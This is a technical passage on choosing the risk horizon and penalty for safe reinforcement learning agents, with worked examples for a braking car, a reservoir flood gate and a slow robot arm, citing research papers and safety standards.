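| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The proof has a small off-by-one error. The assumption counts H* steps from the irrecoverable state, but the proof counts them from the action that leads there, one step earlier, so the exponent should strictly be H* + 1. This changes 151 to 153, which doesn't matter here, but the same error in N would leave the car one step short.

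The required penalty grows so fast because the agent discounts it. At γ = 0.99, less than 1 percent of the penalty's weight remains after 500 steps. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) found the same exponential growth with a one-off penalty. The paper proves that any penalty above the required minimum gives a policy that is both safe and as rewarding as safety permits, so in theory the designer can choose a huge one. It also warns that an arbitrarily large penalty may cause poor exploration and numerical trouble. A constraint without discounting over a fixed horizon of N steps avoids this problem, since a crash 500 steps away counts in full if N is at least 500, but it does not count at all if N is smaller.

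A penalty also works only for a designer who allows no risk. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can stay put for no reward or earn 1 point by taking an action that leads to failure. The best policy within their small risk limit takes the dangerous action 10 percent of the time. The agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 the agent is indifferent, so the penalty gives it no reason to choose the permitted 10 percent.

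### What the simulated robots showed

Thomas and colleagues turned their theory into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization. The agent trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward. It uses these networks to simulate H steps of its current policy from states it has visited, then trains its value estimates and policy on both the real and simulated data. It recalculates C as it discovers the range of rewards. H should ideally exceed the unknown H*, but prediction errors build up as the agent simulates more steps.

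They tested it on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for large actions. A violation was a fall or, for the cheetah, its head touching the ground. Over five runs per method, the algorithm's returns were similar to or higher than those of four safe learning methods that did not use a predictive model, with a fraction of the violations. Setting C to 0 led to more violations. Larger values of C reduced violations but slowed the growth of reward.

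The researchers tried H = 5 and H = 10, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used it for all four robots. This is weak evidence about how long a risk horizon should be. The agent can learn to avoid a violation more than H steps away, because the value estimates pass the penalty back from each state to the one before. If H also replaces the unknown H* in the penalty formula, as seems likely, then raising H also raises the penalty, which could account for some of the improvement. The researchers also did not measure H* for any of the robots.

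The theoretical guarantee does not cover the tested algorithm either. The guarantee requires the agent to plan for the worst next state possible under its model. The tested algorithm averages over its networks instead, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

The results also don't show how the methods compare when harm comes after a long delay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* tuned the competing methods' cost discount factor over only three values, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and used 0.5 for the cheetah and 0.6 for the other tasks, according to its appendix. With a factor of 0.6, a fall ten steps away keeps 0.6 percent of its weight, so these methods could hardly have reacted to long-delayed harm.

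*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports another comparison of short horizons. An agent with a risk horizon of two steps failed 77 times before its success rate passed 75 percent, while an agent with a horizon of three steps failed 68 times. The paper suggests that the longer horizon may have helped the agent avoid states from which danger was inevitable. It also notes that a longer horizon raises every risk estimate, so adding a step may have had the same effect as lowering the threshold. Running the two-step agent with a lower threshold would help separate these explanations.

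### Estimating H*

A designer can estimate H* from the physics of the system, from records of past failures or by rewinding a simulator.

For a moving machine, the physical estimate is the time before a command takes effect plus the time needed to stop. Suppose the car's sensors and software take 0.2 seconds to respond and its brakes take another 0.3 seconds to engage. The car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow, so the brake command must come at least 50 metres from the obstacle instead of 40, and H* rises from 40 steps to 45. When harm has to travel before it does damage, travel time matters more than stopping time. If a chemical enters a 300-metre pipe flowing at 2 metres per second and nothing can remove it on the way, it reaches the outlet after 150 seconds. The designer should use the worst conditions in which the system will operate. For example, if a wet road halves the car's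 deceleration, its stopping time doubles to 8 seconds.

When there is no simple formula, a designer can run the safest known action from many starting states. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) simulates a car braking as hard as it can before a fixed obstacle, starting from a dense grid of distances and speeds, to find the boundary between states where the car can stop and states where it cannot. The longest time to impact among the failed runs would be an estimate of H*. The boundary is also useful for testing a trained policy. Three of the five constrained learning methods compared in the paper produced policies that failed to stop in time from at least one of 15 starting states.

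Hao and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate long-term risk. When violations are recorded as yes or no and the policy makes no random choices, their risk measure equals γ raised to the number of steps before the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.67 corresponds to 40 steps. This is the delay under the trained policy, and another policy might delay the violation longer.

#### Records of past failures

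Records are useful when experiments would be dangerous or unethical. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) studies intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It defines a "dead-end" as a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, the medical equivalent of an irrecoverable state.

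The researchers trained one network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. With the sign reversed, its ideal output is the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve, so a value of 1 marks a dead-end. A second network, with a reward of +1 for survival, provides a check. The researchers concluded that 12 percent of the treatments given to patients who later died had reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. For a controller deciding every four hours, that would be six steps.

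To estimate H* from such records, a designer would measure the time from the first dead-end to each failure and look at the longest delays. This estimate is likely to be too short. Fatemi and colleagues note that networks of this kind often overestimate values, which makes them miss dead-ends. If a network detects a dead-end late, the measured time to failure will be shorter than the true time. The records also cover only the treatments that doctors chose, so the network has to estimate from other patients' data whether a different treatment might have worked.

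#### Rewinding a simulator

In a simulator, the designer can test this directly. After a failure, the designer restores an earlier state and runs a good policy to see whether it can prevent the violation. If the policy fails, the designer goes back further. The boundary lies between the last state that the policy can rescue and the first that it cannot. The designer should then run the policy from the first state it cannot rescue and count the steps before the violation. Counting the steps in the original run may give too small a number, because the agent that caused the failure may have done nothing to postpone it.

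In *SimPT*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used this kind of rewinding to collect training data for robot arms. Their basic version saved the simulator's state every 50 steps. After a failure, a motion-planning program tried to complete the task from the latest saved state, then from earlier ones. This version rescued 93.4 percent of failed runs but needed 3,781 attempts. A version that saved the latest state at each stage of the task, such as reaching, grasping and lifting, rescued 98.9 percent with 945 attempts.

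Saving the state every 50 steps locates the boundary only to within 50 steps. A designer who needs more precision can test the state halfway between the last success and the first failure, then repeat. Six such tests narrow a gap of 50 steps to one step.

The result also depends on the policy that attempts the rescue. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) used a robot's own policy to estimate its "point of no return". They restored 838 states from 51 failed runs and ran about four continuations from each state, with some randomness in the robot's actions. They placed the point of no return where nearly all later attempts failed. They acknowledge that this measures what that policy can rescue, not what is physically possible. A weak policy makes the point of no return appear too early.

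Their other cautions apply to most uses of the method. Four attempts are very few, since all four will fail 32 percent of the time even if a state offers a one-in-four chance of rescue. The attempts also had to finish within the original limit of 520 steps. With fewer than 100 steps left, only 0.2 percent succeeded, against roughly 20 percent with 200 steps left, so a late state could look hopeless only because the robot had run out of time. In their experiment, failure meant not finishing the task by the limit. Someone estimating H* should instead count the steps to a physical violation, such as a collision, and give every rescue attempt the same amount of time.

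The largest delay in a sample is usually smaller than the largest possible delay. If none of 300 independent failures has a delay above 60 steps, the designer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such failures take longer. The remaining risk is a reason to add a margin to the horizon, especially if the tests left out high speeds, heavy loads or other conditions that could lengthen the delay.

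### From seconds to steps

Physical delays come in seconds, but N counts decisions. If T is the longest delay and Δt is the time between decisions, then

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{T}{\Delta t}\right\rceil+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra step is for the action that makes harm unavoidable. For the car's 4-second stopping time, the formula gives these values:

| Time between decisions | H* | N | Time covered |
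|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 8 | 9 | 4.5 seconds |
| 0.1 seconds | 40 | 41 | 4.1 seconds |
| 0.02 seconds | 200 | 201 | 4.02 seconds |

If an engineer increases the control rate from 10 to 50 decisions per second and leaves N at 41, the window shrinks from 4.1 seconds to 0.82. The agent now predicts a crash under full braking only when the obstacle is less than 15 metres away, and hits it at almost 16 metres per second. If the engineer instead slows the controller to two decisions per second, the same N covers 20.5 seconds, about five times as long as necessary.

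The penalty method needs a similar correction because its discount applies at every step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, C must exceed about 0.5 when H* is 40 and 6.5 when H* is 200. The engineer can keep the original value of C by raising γ to 0.998, which gives about the same discount per second as before. Many simulators calculate several physical steps for each decision, and N should be the number of decisions.

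A controller that acts less often needs fewer steps to cover the same delay, but it may react too slowly to fast events. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions*. Combustion waves circle the engine's chamber, and the wave pattern can take about 25 rotations to change substantially. A controller that acts ten times per rotation would need about 250 steps to cover that change. The researchers described the engine from a viewpoint that moves with the waves, which made the pattern look almost still. Controllers trained this way could act less often and still influence individual waves. A similar change of viewpoint may let a designer reduce a very large N and still cover the whole delay.

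### When H* is infinite or uncertain

Some systems have no finite H*. Suppose a robot can recover from a lean of up to 10 degrees. Beyond that limit, even its strongest correction cannot stop the excess lean from growing by 10 percent per step, and the robot falls when the excess reaches 10 degrees. It falls after 49 steps if it starts 0.1 degrees past the limit, and after 97 steps if it starts 0.001 degrees past. The delay has no maximum, because the robot can always start closer to the limit.

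Massiani and colleagues note that smooth mathematical models often predict unlimited delays of this kind, even when real machines fail within a bounded time. A designer can respond by choosing a margin. For this robot, N = 50 misses only actions that take it less than 0.1 degrees past the limit. Keeping the robot well below 10 degrees makes such actions less likely.

Random delays between a mistake and the resulting failure cause a similar problem. Fatemi and colleagues tested their method in a small grid world where an agent could wander for a random number of steps after entering a dead-end before it died. If the chance of dying is 10 percent at each step, there is no maximum delay, but 99 percent of deaths occur within 44 steps. The designer then has to decide what share of failures the horizon should cover.

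Noise also blurs the boundary itself. On an icy road, a car 45 metres from an obstacle may stop in time on most occasions but not all, so there may be no point at which a crash changes from avoidable to certain. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues suggest a way to extend their theory to such systems, but they did not test it. They call an action p-irrecoverable if the probability of an eventual violation is at least p even under the safest later policy. They then assume that any such action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next.

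The paper's penalty formula works only if q multiplied by γ to the power H is greater than p. But according to the appendix, q cannot exceed p, which makes this condition impossible to meet. The two can be reconciled only if every action's risk is either clearly below p or well above it. With γ = 0.99, H = 100 and p = 0.1, every action with an unavoidable risk of at least 10 percent would need a risk of at least 27 percent within the next 100 steps. A single action with an unavoidable risk of 15 percent would break the guarantee. In a noisy system, the designer can use H* to choose a starting value for N, but still has to decide how much risk to accept.

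The guarantee for Lin and colleagues' tabular algorithm does not avoid these difficulties, because it holds only if the designer has already found every irrecoverable state and marked it as unsafe.

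## Two worked examples: a flood gate and a slow robot arm

A flood gate may need most of a day's warning, while a slow robot arm may need a fifth of a second. The rule from the braking car example gives the smallest adequate N for both. The two calculations below use round numbers and don't describe any real installation. No published study appears to have tested a fixed risk horizon on real gates. The nearest evidence comes from simulated reservoirs, canals and sea gates. Most of it concerns how far ahead a controller forecasts, which is different from N but limits how large N can usefully be.

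### The last moment to open the gate

Suppose a reservoir can take another 10 million cubic metres of water before it overflows. A river brings in 200 m³/s and the gate releases the same amount, so the level is steady. The gate can release at most 1,000 m³/s. A forecast storm will raise the inflow to 1,500 m³/s for 12 hours, or 43,200 seconds.

Even with the gate at its limit, the reservoir gains 500 m³/s during the storm:

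$$(1{,}500-1{,}000)\times 43{,}200 = 21.6\ \text{million m}^3$$

The spare storage covers 10 million of this, so the agent has to make room for another 11.6 million m³ before the storm begins. At full release the stored volume falls by only 800 m³/s, because the river keeps adding 200. Making the room therefore takes

$$\frac{11{,}600{,}000}{1{,}000-200}=14{,}500\ \text{seconds}\approx 4.0\ \text{hours}$$

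If the gate opens slightly too late, the reservoir overflows only near the end of the storm, about 16 hours after the last moment when opening the gate would have prevented it.

Now suppose the agent makes one decision an hour, on the hour, and the storm also begins on the hour. Four hours of full release remove 11.52 million m³, just short of the target. An agent that has done nothing by four hours before the storm is therefore in an irrecoverable state. The overflow follows in the 16th hour from that point, so H* is 16 steps. Including the decision an hour earlier to leave the gate alone adds a step, so N should be 17. With N = 17, the agent detects five hours before the storm that it can no longer wait. It needs to release only 22 m³/s more than usual for that hour, provided it then opens the gate fully.

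A storm that begins a minute or so after the hour can raise the count to 18, so a margin of a step or two is sensible. The type of storm matters much more. If the inflow rises to only 1,200 m³/s but stays there for 36 hours, the agent must start 5.5 hours beforehand, and the overflow can come more than 41 hours after the last moment when the agent could have prevented it. This weaker storm therefore needs a horizon more than twice as long. The designer should calculate N from the longest storm the reservoir must survive as well as the strongest.

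### What a six-hour look-ahead misses

Suppose instead that N is 6 and that the agent predicts the water level assuming it will respond as well as possible from the next step on. One hour before the storm, it finds no danger in leaving the gate alone, because if it opened the gate fully when the storm arrived, the spare storage would last 5.6 hours and the overflow would fall just outside the window. When the storm begins, the overflow falls inside the window whatever the agent does, and it is too late to prevent 11.6 million m³ from going over the top.

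The agent gets an earlier warning if risk is computed under a passive policy. If the gate stays at 200 m³/s throughout, the storm adds 1,300 m³/s and fills the spare storage in 2.1 hours. With a six-step window, the agent can then predict the overflow three hours before the storm. The table is for an agent that holds the level steady until its first warning and then opens the gate fully.

| N (hourly steps) | Policy assumed in the prediction | First warning | Water that still overflows |
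|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Best response | As the storm begins | 11.6 million m³ |
| 12 | Best response | 3 hours before | 3.0 million m³ |
| 17 | Best response | 5 hours before | None |
| 6 | Passive | 3 hours before | 3.0 million m³ |
| 8 | Passive | 5 hours before | None |

A passive prediction with N = 8 does the same job as 17 steps, but it also raises false alarms. If a storm brings 1,000 m³/s for 12 hours, the gate can release all the water as it arrives, so the reservoir is never in danger. The passive prediction still shows an overflow after 3.5 hours. An agent that had to keep this predicted risk low would release stored water unnecessarily.

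The agent may also stop being passive during training. Once it learns to respond, even if too late to prevent the overflow, the predicted overflow moves later and can fall outside an eight-step window, as with the braking car. A designer who relies on the passive prediction has to keep the passive policy fixed and train a separate critic on it.

### A town six hours downstream

Suppose water from the dam takes six hours to reach a town, where the river can carry 1,000 m³/s. If the reservoir overflows, it sends 1,500 m³/s downstream and the town floods six hours later. If the designer lists only flooding in the town as unsafe, the delay grows from 16 hours to 22 and N from 17 to 23. Listing the overflow itself as unsafe brings N back to 17, since the flood is certain to follow. Marking a reliable early sign of harm as unsafe is usually easier than lengthening the horizon to include the harm.

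Conditions at the town can also affect when the gate must open. Suppose the storm also swells a stream that joins the river at the town and adds 200 m³/s for the same 12 hours. The dam may then contribute only 800 m³/s to the flow there during those hours. Water takes six hours to travel from the dam to the town, so the lower limit applies to water released between six hours before the storm and six hours into it. The storm now adds 25.9 million m³ to the reservoir instead of 21.6 million, and the agent can't make room as quickly beforehand. It must start 7.0 hours before the storm instead of 4.0. N rises to 20 if the overflow counts as the unsafe event and to 26 if only the flood in the town does.

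An agent can plan this way only if it knows how much water is already in the river. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Multireservoir Hydropower Management* (Castro-Freibott, García-Sánchez et al., 2025) deals with a similar delay between dams and turbines. In its simulator, the flow through a turbine is an average of earlier releases, over a range of delays that depends on the length of the channel, so the state includes recent releases along with forecast inflows and electricity prices. Without the recent releases, the agent might not be able to tell whether a large volume of water was on its way or none. In the town example, the agent would need at least the last six hourly releases.

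Such delays complicate learning more when time steps are short. Peacock (2020), in *A Value-Function Based Method for Incorporating Ensemble Forecasts*, notes that when a step is shorter than the water's travel time, the reward for a release arrives in a later step. Peacock's method for California's Russian River first uses deep reinforcement learning to estimate how good each state of the reservoir is when no forecast is available. A search then finds the best releases over the forecast period, using that estimate to value the final state. Peacock tried forecasts from 1 to 15 days long. With the estimate, the search can account for events after a short forecast ends, much as the learned estimate kept the one-step truck planner from colliding.

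Delays in a canal can also exceed the agent's reward horizon, apparently without harm. *Backstepping-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Wide-Range Saint-Venant Canal Regulation* (Wang and Qi, 2026) trains a controller for the gate at the lower end of a simulated 11.2-kilometre reach of the Sambre River. The simulated water is about four metres deep, and waves travel through it at roughly 6.4 metres per second, so a change at the gate takes almost half an hour to reach the other end. The agent decides every 5 seconds with a discount factor γ of 0.995, so its reward horizon is 200 steps, or about 17 minutes, by the 1/(1 − γ) convention. The controller still remained stable when the depth started 6.3 percent and the flow 20 percent away from their targets, conditions under which a conventional controller failed.

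This horizon was long enough because the agent observes depth and flow along the whole reach, and its reward falls as soon as any part of the canal is off target. Feedback on a mistake therefore doesn't take half an hour to arrive. An overflow that is penalized only when it happens gives no such early signal, so the result does not support using a 17-minute risk horizon at a flood gate.

### A horizon cannot replace a forecast

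The calculation for the reservoir assumed that the agent knew about the storm. Suppose instead that its state contains only the water level and the current inflow. Five hours before the storm, this state is the same as on any calm evening, so the agent has to act the same way on both. If a storm follows one such evening in 100, the best possible estimate of the risk is about 1 percent, and the agent either makes room every evening or never does. Raising N from 17 to 170 cannot help, because the extra steps contain no information about whether a storm is coming.

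The designer can supply the forecast as an input. *Reinforcement learning for water system control* (Lambregts, 2022) did this for the gate and pumps at IJmuiden, which drain a Dutch canal system into the North Sea. The agent received forecasts for the next 48 hours and the current state of the system. In a simulation of two years it had not trained on, it was very successful at keeping the water at safe levels, but its energy costs were about 50 percent higher than those of model predictive control. The agent used the gate almost optimally, but its pumping had no clear relation to the price of electricity, so having the forecasts did not ensure that it learned to use them well. The forecasts were historical records with no errors, which made the test easier than real operation.

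Another option is to put the forecast into the simulator where the agent trains. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the 14 gates between the North Sea and Ringkøbing Fjord in Denmark. The fjord's water level should stay between 0 and 25 centimetres above a reference level, to protect property from flooding and nesting sites from drying out. The agent can change the gates every ten minutes, and it trains on simulations of the next three days, or 432 steps. A new forecast arrives every six hours, and training a new controller takes about one hour. The finished controller receives water levels, the wind and whether a boat is waiting, but not the forecast, which influences it only through training.

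The researchers chose three days because the weather forecast is valid for that long, and they did not compare other lengths. They simulated three periods from 2018 and compared the learned controllers with a fixed rule that ignores the forecast and is based on the operators' guidelines.

| Sea level | Time in the safe range, fixed rule | Time in the safe range, learned controller | Range of fjord levels, fixed rule |
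|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tides | 63.2% | 100% | −0.1 to 7.3 cm |
| Low | 82.0% | 100% | −0.2 to 14.7 cm |
| High | 76.9% | 100% | 5.5 to 27.0 cm |

The first row is the weakest case for looking ahead, although it looks like the strongest. The fixed rule kept draining the fjord until the level reached exactly 0, the bottom of the safe range. The level was outside the range more than a third of the time, but never by more than about a millimetre. An operator could probably fix this without any forecast by closing the gates a centimetre earlier.

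The period of high seas is better evidence. When the sea is above the fjord and the wind is strong enough, the fixed rule lets seawater in until the fjord reaches the top of the safe range. That leaves no room for stream water, which keeps flowing in while the high sea prevents the fjord from draining. The fjord rose to 27 centimetres under the fixed rule, compared with 17.2 under the learned controller, which had trained on a simulation of the coming high water.

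A three-day horizon would not always be enough at this fjord. In January the streams raise its level by about 2.6 centimetres a day when the gates are shut, so a three-day simulation shows an overflow from the streams only once the level is within 8 centimetres of the top. If the sea then stayed high for a week, the agent could run out of room, and it could not have predicted this earlier because no valid forecast reached that far. The test also provides little evidence about how the controllers handle wrong forecasts, because training included sea-level errors of only up to half a centimetre and the researchers tested each controller on the same three days it had trained for.

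### Storms that never come

A long horizon can lead an agent to act on a forecast storm that never arrives. In the example, the reservoir loses 11.6 million m³ of stored water to a false alarm, about as much as 200,000 people use in a year at 150 litres a day each. The seriousness of the loss depends on the season. With an inflow of 200 m³/s, the reservoir could recover the water in 16 hours with its gate shut. In a drought with an inflow of 10 m³/s, it would take 13 days.

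A long horizon does not have to cause false alarms. An agent that sees a possible storm five days away can leave the gate alone, because five hours' notice is enough and better forecasts will arrive in the meantime. If the risk estimate accounts for the agent's ability to open the gate later, the distant storm adds almost nothing to it. False alarms become a problem when the estimate is based on a passive policy, or when making room takes so long that the agent cannot wait for a better forecast. If the reservoir needed ten times as much extra room, the agent would have to start full release through the same gate 40 hours before the storm.

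Hydrologists have studied this trade-off for years, though for forecast length rather than a risk constraint. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying effective forecast horizon for real-time reservoir operation*, found that results improve quickly as a short forecast gets longer, but that beyond a certain length the added information can be too uncertain to guide a decision. The most useful length, which they call the effective forecast horizon, lies in between and depends on both the reservoir and the forecast.

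At Lake Como in Italy, forecast errors greatly shortened the horizon that a learning algorithm chose. In *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm chose both the rule for releasing water and the forecast to use. It balanced floods on the shore, water shortages downstream and low lake levels over a simulated 20 years. It could use a local forecast for the next two or three days and two European forecasts that reached weeks or months ahead. It consistently chose the forecast of total inflow over the next three days. With perfect forecasts instead of real ones, it chose a horizon of 20 to 25 days.

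The lake was the same in both tests, so the difference comes from the quality of the forecasts. A designer who tests a horizon with perfect forecasts is therefore likely to choose one that is too long for real use. In another test, where the algorithm could use two forecasts at once, it kept the three-day forecast and added one covering between 9 and 38 days, but this improved the results only slightly. Rules that did best on water shortages or low levels used a second forecast of 30 days or more, while those that controlled floods best used one of about two weeks.

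The forecast length needed also depends on the size of the store. In *Determining Inflow Forecast Horizon for Reservoir Operation*, Zhao, Cai and Li (2019) separate the forecast length that would be sufficient if uncertainty did not matter, which increases with reservoir size, from the length that is still reliable enough to act on, which increases with forecast accuracy. *How long is long enough?* (2024) found that energy stores that take longer to fill and empty need a longer forecast, often well above 48 hours, while leakage shortens the forecast they need. When the sufficient length exceeds the reliable one, no choice of N is fully satisfactory, and the designer can either keep more storage empty at all times or accept more risk.

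### What operators do

Human operators often look further ahead than the flood calculation requires. *Inferred inflow forecast horizons guiding reservoir release decisions across the United States* (Turner, Xu and Voisin, 2020) used records from 316 dams to find, for each week of the year, the span of future inflow that best explained how much water operators had released. Extrapolating to 1,927 large dams, the paper estimated that operators at about 80 percent of them use medium- or long-range forecasts for at least part of the year. Operators at some dams in the mountains of the western United States appear to use forecasts that extend more than six weeks ahead, probably because the depth of winter snow indicates how much water will arrive in spring.

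These figures are unsuitable as values of N for a flood gate. The researchers worked with weekly totals, which cannot show how an operator responds to a storm over a few hours. They also had to use the inflow that later occurred in place of the operator's forecast. The long horizons mainly concern how much water to store for the season, so they are closer to a reward horizon than to a risk horizon.

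Operators seldom use optimisation methods such as model predictive control in real time, although it would be a natural way to build an explicit look-ahead into flood operations. Koo, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing operator's risk averseness in model predictive control*, attribute this to a gap between what researchers assume and what operators need. For example, operators want few, small changes to the planned releases, but a controller that replans every hour may keep revising them. Koo and colleagues added this preference to their controller, which did better than standard versions in a simulation of South Korea's Daecheong reservoir.

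The results of such simulations also depend on how forecast errors are modeled. The preprint of the same study, *Balancing Operators Risk Averseness in Model Predictive Control* (2024), assumes that the error in predicted inflow grows with each step into the future, with constants chosen somewhat arbitrarily to give errors of roughly realistic size. If real errors grew twice as fast as assumed, the best look-ahead would probably be shorter. Anyone who selects N in a simulator should therefore measure how forecast errors grow at the actual site.

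Courts have also had to consider how far to trust a forecast. In January 2011 floods struck Brisbane, Australia, which lies downstream of Wivenhoe Dam. According to *Water authority levels a dam good defence*, an account of the case by the law firm Barry Nilsson, the dam's manual required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts when deciding on releases. On the morning of 11 January they released a large volume of water, which combined with heavy rain in the catchment to flood homes and businesses. Nearly 7,000 people and organisations had a stake in the resulting lawsuit.

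In November 2019 the trial court found all three defendants (the State of Queensland and the water companies SunWater and Seqwater) negligent. *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (Ford and Gardner, 2021) puts the compensation at about 800 million Australian dollars. The state and SunWater settled their half of the liability. Seqwater appealed, and in September 2021 the appeal court found it not liable, according to *Current Stage of Case*, a timeline by the litigation funder IMF Bentham. The NSW Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) lists the "use of best available rainfall forecasts" and the "scope for professional judgment" among the issues.

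The ruling does not establish how far ahead the engineers should have looked. *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, by the state's own lawyers at Crown Law, explains that part of the appeal concerned whether Queensland law held a public authority to a lower standard of care. The case is still relevant to choosing N for a dam, because Wivenhoe has to store drinking water as well as reduce floods, and releasing water for a storm that misses wastes drinking water. The engineers could weigh that loss as events unfolded. A designer who fixes N and a risk threshold makes much of the same judgment in advance, for every storm, and should write down the reasons.

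### The robot arm

A slow robot arm can stop almost at once, so it needs far less warning than the reservoir. Suppose its hand moves at 0.25 metres per second, the usual upper limit when a person uses hand controls to move an industrial robot at reduced speed. The sensors and software take 0.1 seconds to respond, and the arm then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, which takes another 0.1 seconds. The arm therefore stops in 0.2 seconds and travels 3.75 centimetres, 2.5 during the delay and 1.25 while braking.

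At 20 decisions per second, each step lasts 0.05 seconds and the stop takes 4 steps. If a fixed obstacle is slightly less than 3.75 centimetres away, a collision is unavoidable and happens within those 4 steps. H* is therefore 4 and N should be 5, which gives a window of 0.25 seconds.

Many collision-avoidance methods need no explicit horizon for this case. They permit only speeds from which the machine can stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle. For this arm, the highest permitted speed v at a distance d satisfies

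$$0.1\,v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 2.5}=d$$

The arm may move at its full 0.25 metres per second when it is 3.75 centimetres from an object, but it must slow to 0.15 metres per second at 2 centimetres. This speed limit prevents the same collisions with fixed objects as a correct five-step look-ahead.

### The distance to keep from a person

People move, and safety standards allow for that. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in a revised edition in 2025 that took in the earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people, ISO/TS 15066. One of the methods it describes is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must stop before a person can reach it. In simplified form, the robot has to start stopping when the distance to the person falls to

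$$S=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+B+C+Z$$

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, T_r is the reaction time, and T_s is the time the robot needs to brake. The robot's speed is v_r, and B is its braking distance. C allows for how far a hand or arm could reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

When the system does not measure how fast the person is moving, the usual assumption is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. In the 0.2 seconds that the arm needs to stop, the person covers 32 centimetres. The arm's own movement adds 3.75 centimetres, for a total of about 36 before the allowances C and Z, which depend on the sensors and can be large. The person may also step forward just after a sensor reading. If the 0.1-second delay does not already include the wait for the next reading, one more time step of 0.05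 seconds adds another 8 centimetres.

The rule covers no more time than the five-step agent's horizon. It requires a distance almost ten times the arm's own stopping distance because it assumes that the person will walk straight at the arm. An agent with N = 5 can react just as early if it also predicts that the person will do this. A learned prediction based on how people usually move will give less warning, because most people in the training data did not walk into the arm.

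### When five steps are too few

**A person walking in.** Suppose the agent's model treats everyone as stationary. When a person is 36 centimetres away, the agent predicts no contact because the arm can move only about 6 centimetres within the window. The agent would need N = 29 to predict contact at that distance from the arm's movement alone. The larger N would hide the fault in the model, but it would also make the arm react to every table and post within 36 centimetres of its path. It would be better to include the person's possible movement in the prediction.

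The opposite mistake is to combine a long window with a prediction in which the arm never stops. Over two seconds, a person could walk 3.2 metres while the arm moves half a metre, so the agent would predict possible contact with anyone within 3.7 metres and might rarely work in a busy room. If the prediction allows the arm to stop, that distance is 36 centimetres however long the window is. A later section covers other ways that stopping as a fallback can change the effect of a longer horizon.

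Suppose the arm picks up a heavy load that reduces its braking to 0.5 metres per second squared. Braking now takes 0.5 seconds and the whole stop takes 0.6 seconds, or 12 steps, so N should be 13. An agent that still uses N = 5 first predicts a collision when a fixed obstacle is 6 centimetres away. The loaded arm needs 8.75 centimetres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.17 metres per second. The separation distance from a person rises from 36 centimetres to 1.05 metres. A designer should calculate N for the heaviest load the arm may carry, just as N for the car should be calculated for its top speed.

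A hanging load can cause harm after the arm has stopped. On a half-metre cable, it swings about 6 centimetres further and reaches that point roughly a third of a second later. The agent's prediction has to include the load as well as the arm, and N has to be long enough to cover the swing.

**A trapped position.** Stopping doesn't help if the arm stops somewhere dangerous. Suppose the arm reaches half a metre into a press that closes on a timer. If it is moving inwards at full speed, it needs 0.2 seconds to stop and another 2.1 seconds to back out. It must therefore start braking at least 2.3 seconds, or 46 steps, before the press closes, so N should be 47. With N = 5, the agent detects the danger only a quarter of a second before the press closes, when the arm has time to move only a few centimetres.

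The same problem arises when the arm presses a person's hand against a table, because stopping there leaves the hand trapped. The safety standards set lower limits on force and pressure for this kind of clamping than for a brief knock. For such positions, the designer has to count the time the arm needs to withdraw, or keep the arm out of them while a person is near.

The delays in the table run from the last useful moment to the harm, and N is one step longer.

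| Case | Delay | Step length | Smallest N | Main error to guard against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood gate, overflow counts as unsafe | 16 hours | 1 hour | 17 | The storm forecast is wrong or missing from the state |
| Flood gate, only flooding in the town counts as unsafe | 22 hours | 1 hour | 23 | The state leaves out water already in the river |
| Robot arm, normal stop | 0.2 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 5 | The model treats people as stationary |
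| Robot arm, heavy load | 0.6 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 13 | The designer uses the stopping time of the unloaded arm |
| Robot arm, inside the press | 2.3 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 47 | The designer assumes that a stopped arm is safe |

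## Setting the risk threshold and the discount together with the horizon

The delay before harm determines the smallest adequate N, but the amount of risk an agent may take depends on both N and the risk threshold, h. The same N can be strict or lax, depending on h.

Suppose a drone in gusty wind has the same chance p of crashing at every step. It survives N steps with probability (1 − p)^N, so its N-step risk is

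$$V_N=1-(1-p)^N$$

With h = 0.05, the drone may fly only if p is at most about 0.0051 when N = 10, and about a tenth of that, 0.00051, when N = 100. The designer can offset the longer horizon by raising the threshold, because a limit of about 0.40 on 100-step risk permits the same wind as a limit of 0.05 on ten-step risk.

Changing only the threshold can also alter an agent's behaviour. In an experiment in *Learning to be Safe* (2020), a simulated spider had to reach a goal beyond two pits of lava while noise disturbed its movements. It took the long way round when the limit on the probability of failure was 0.05, and the direct route between the pits when the limit was 0.2.

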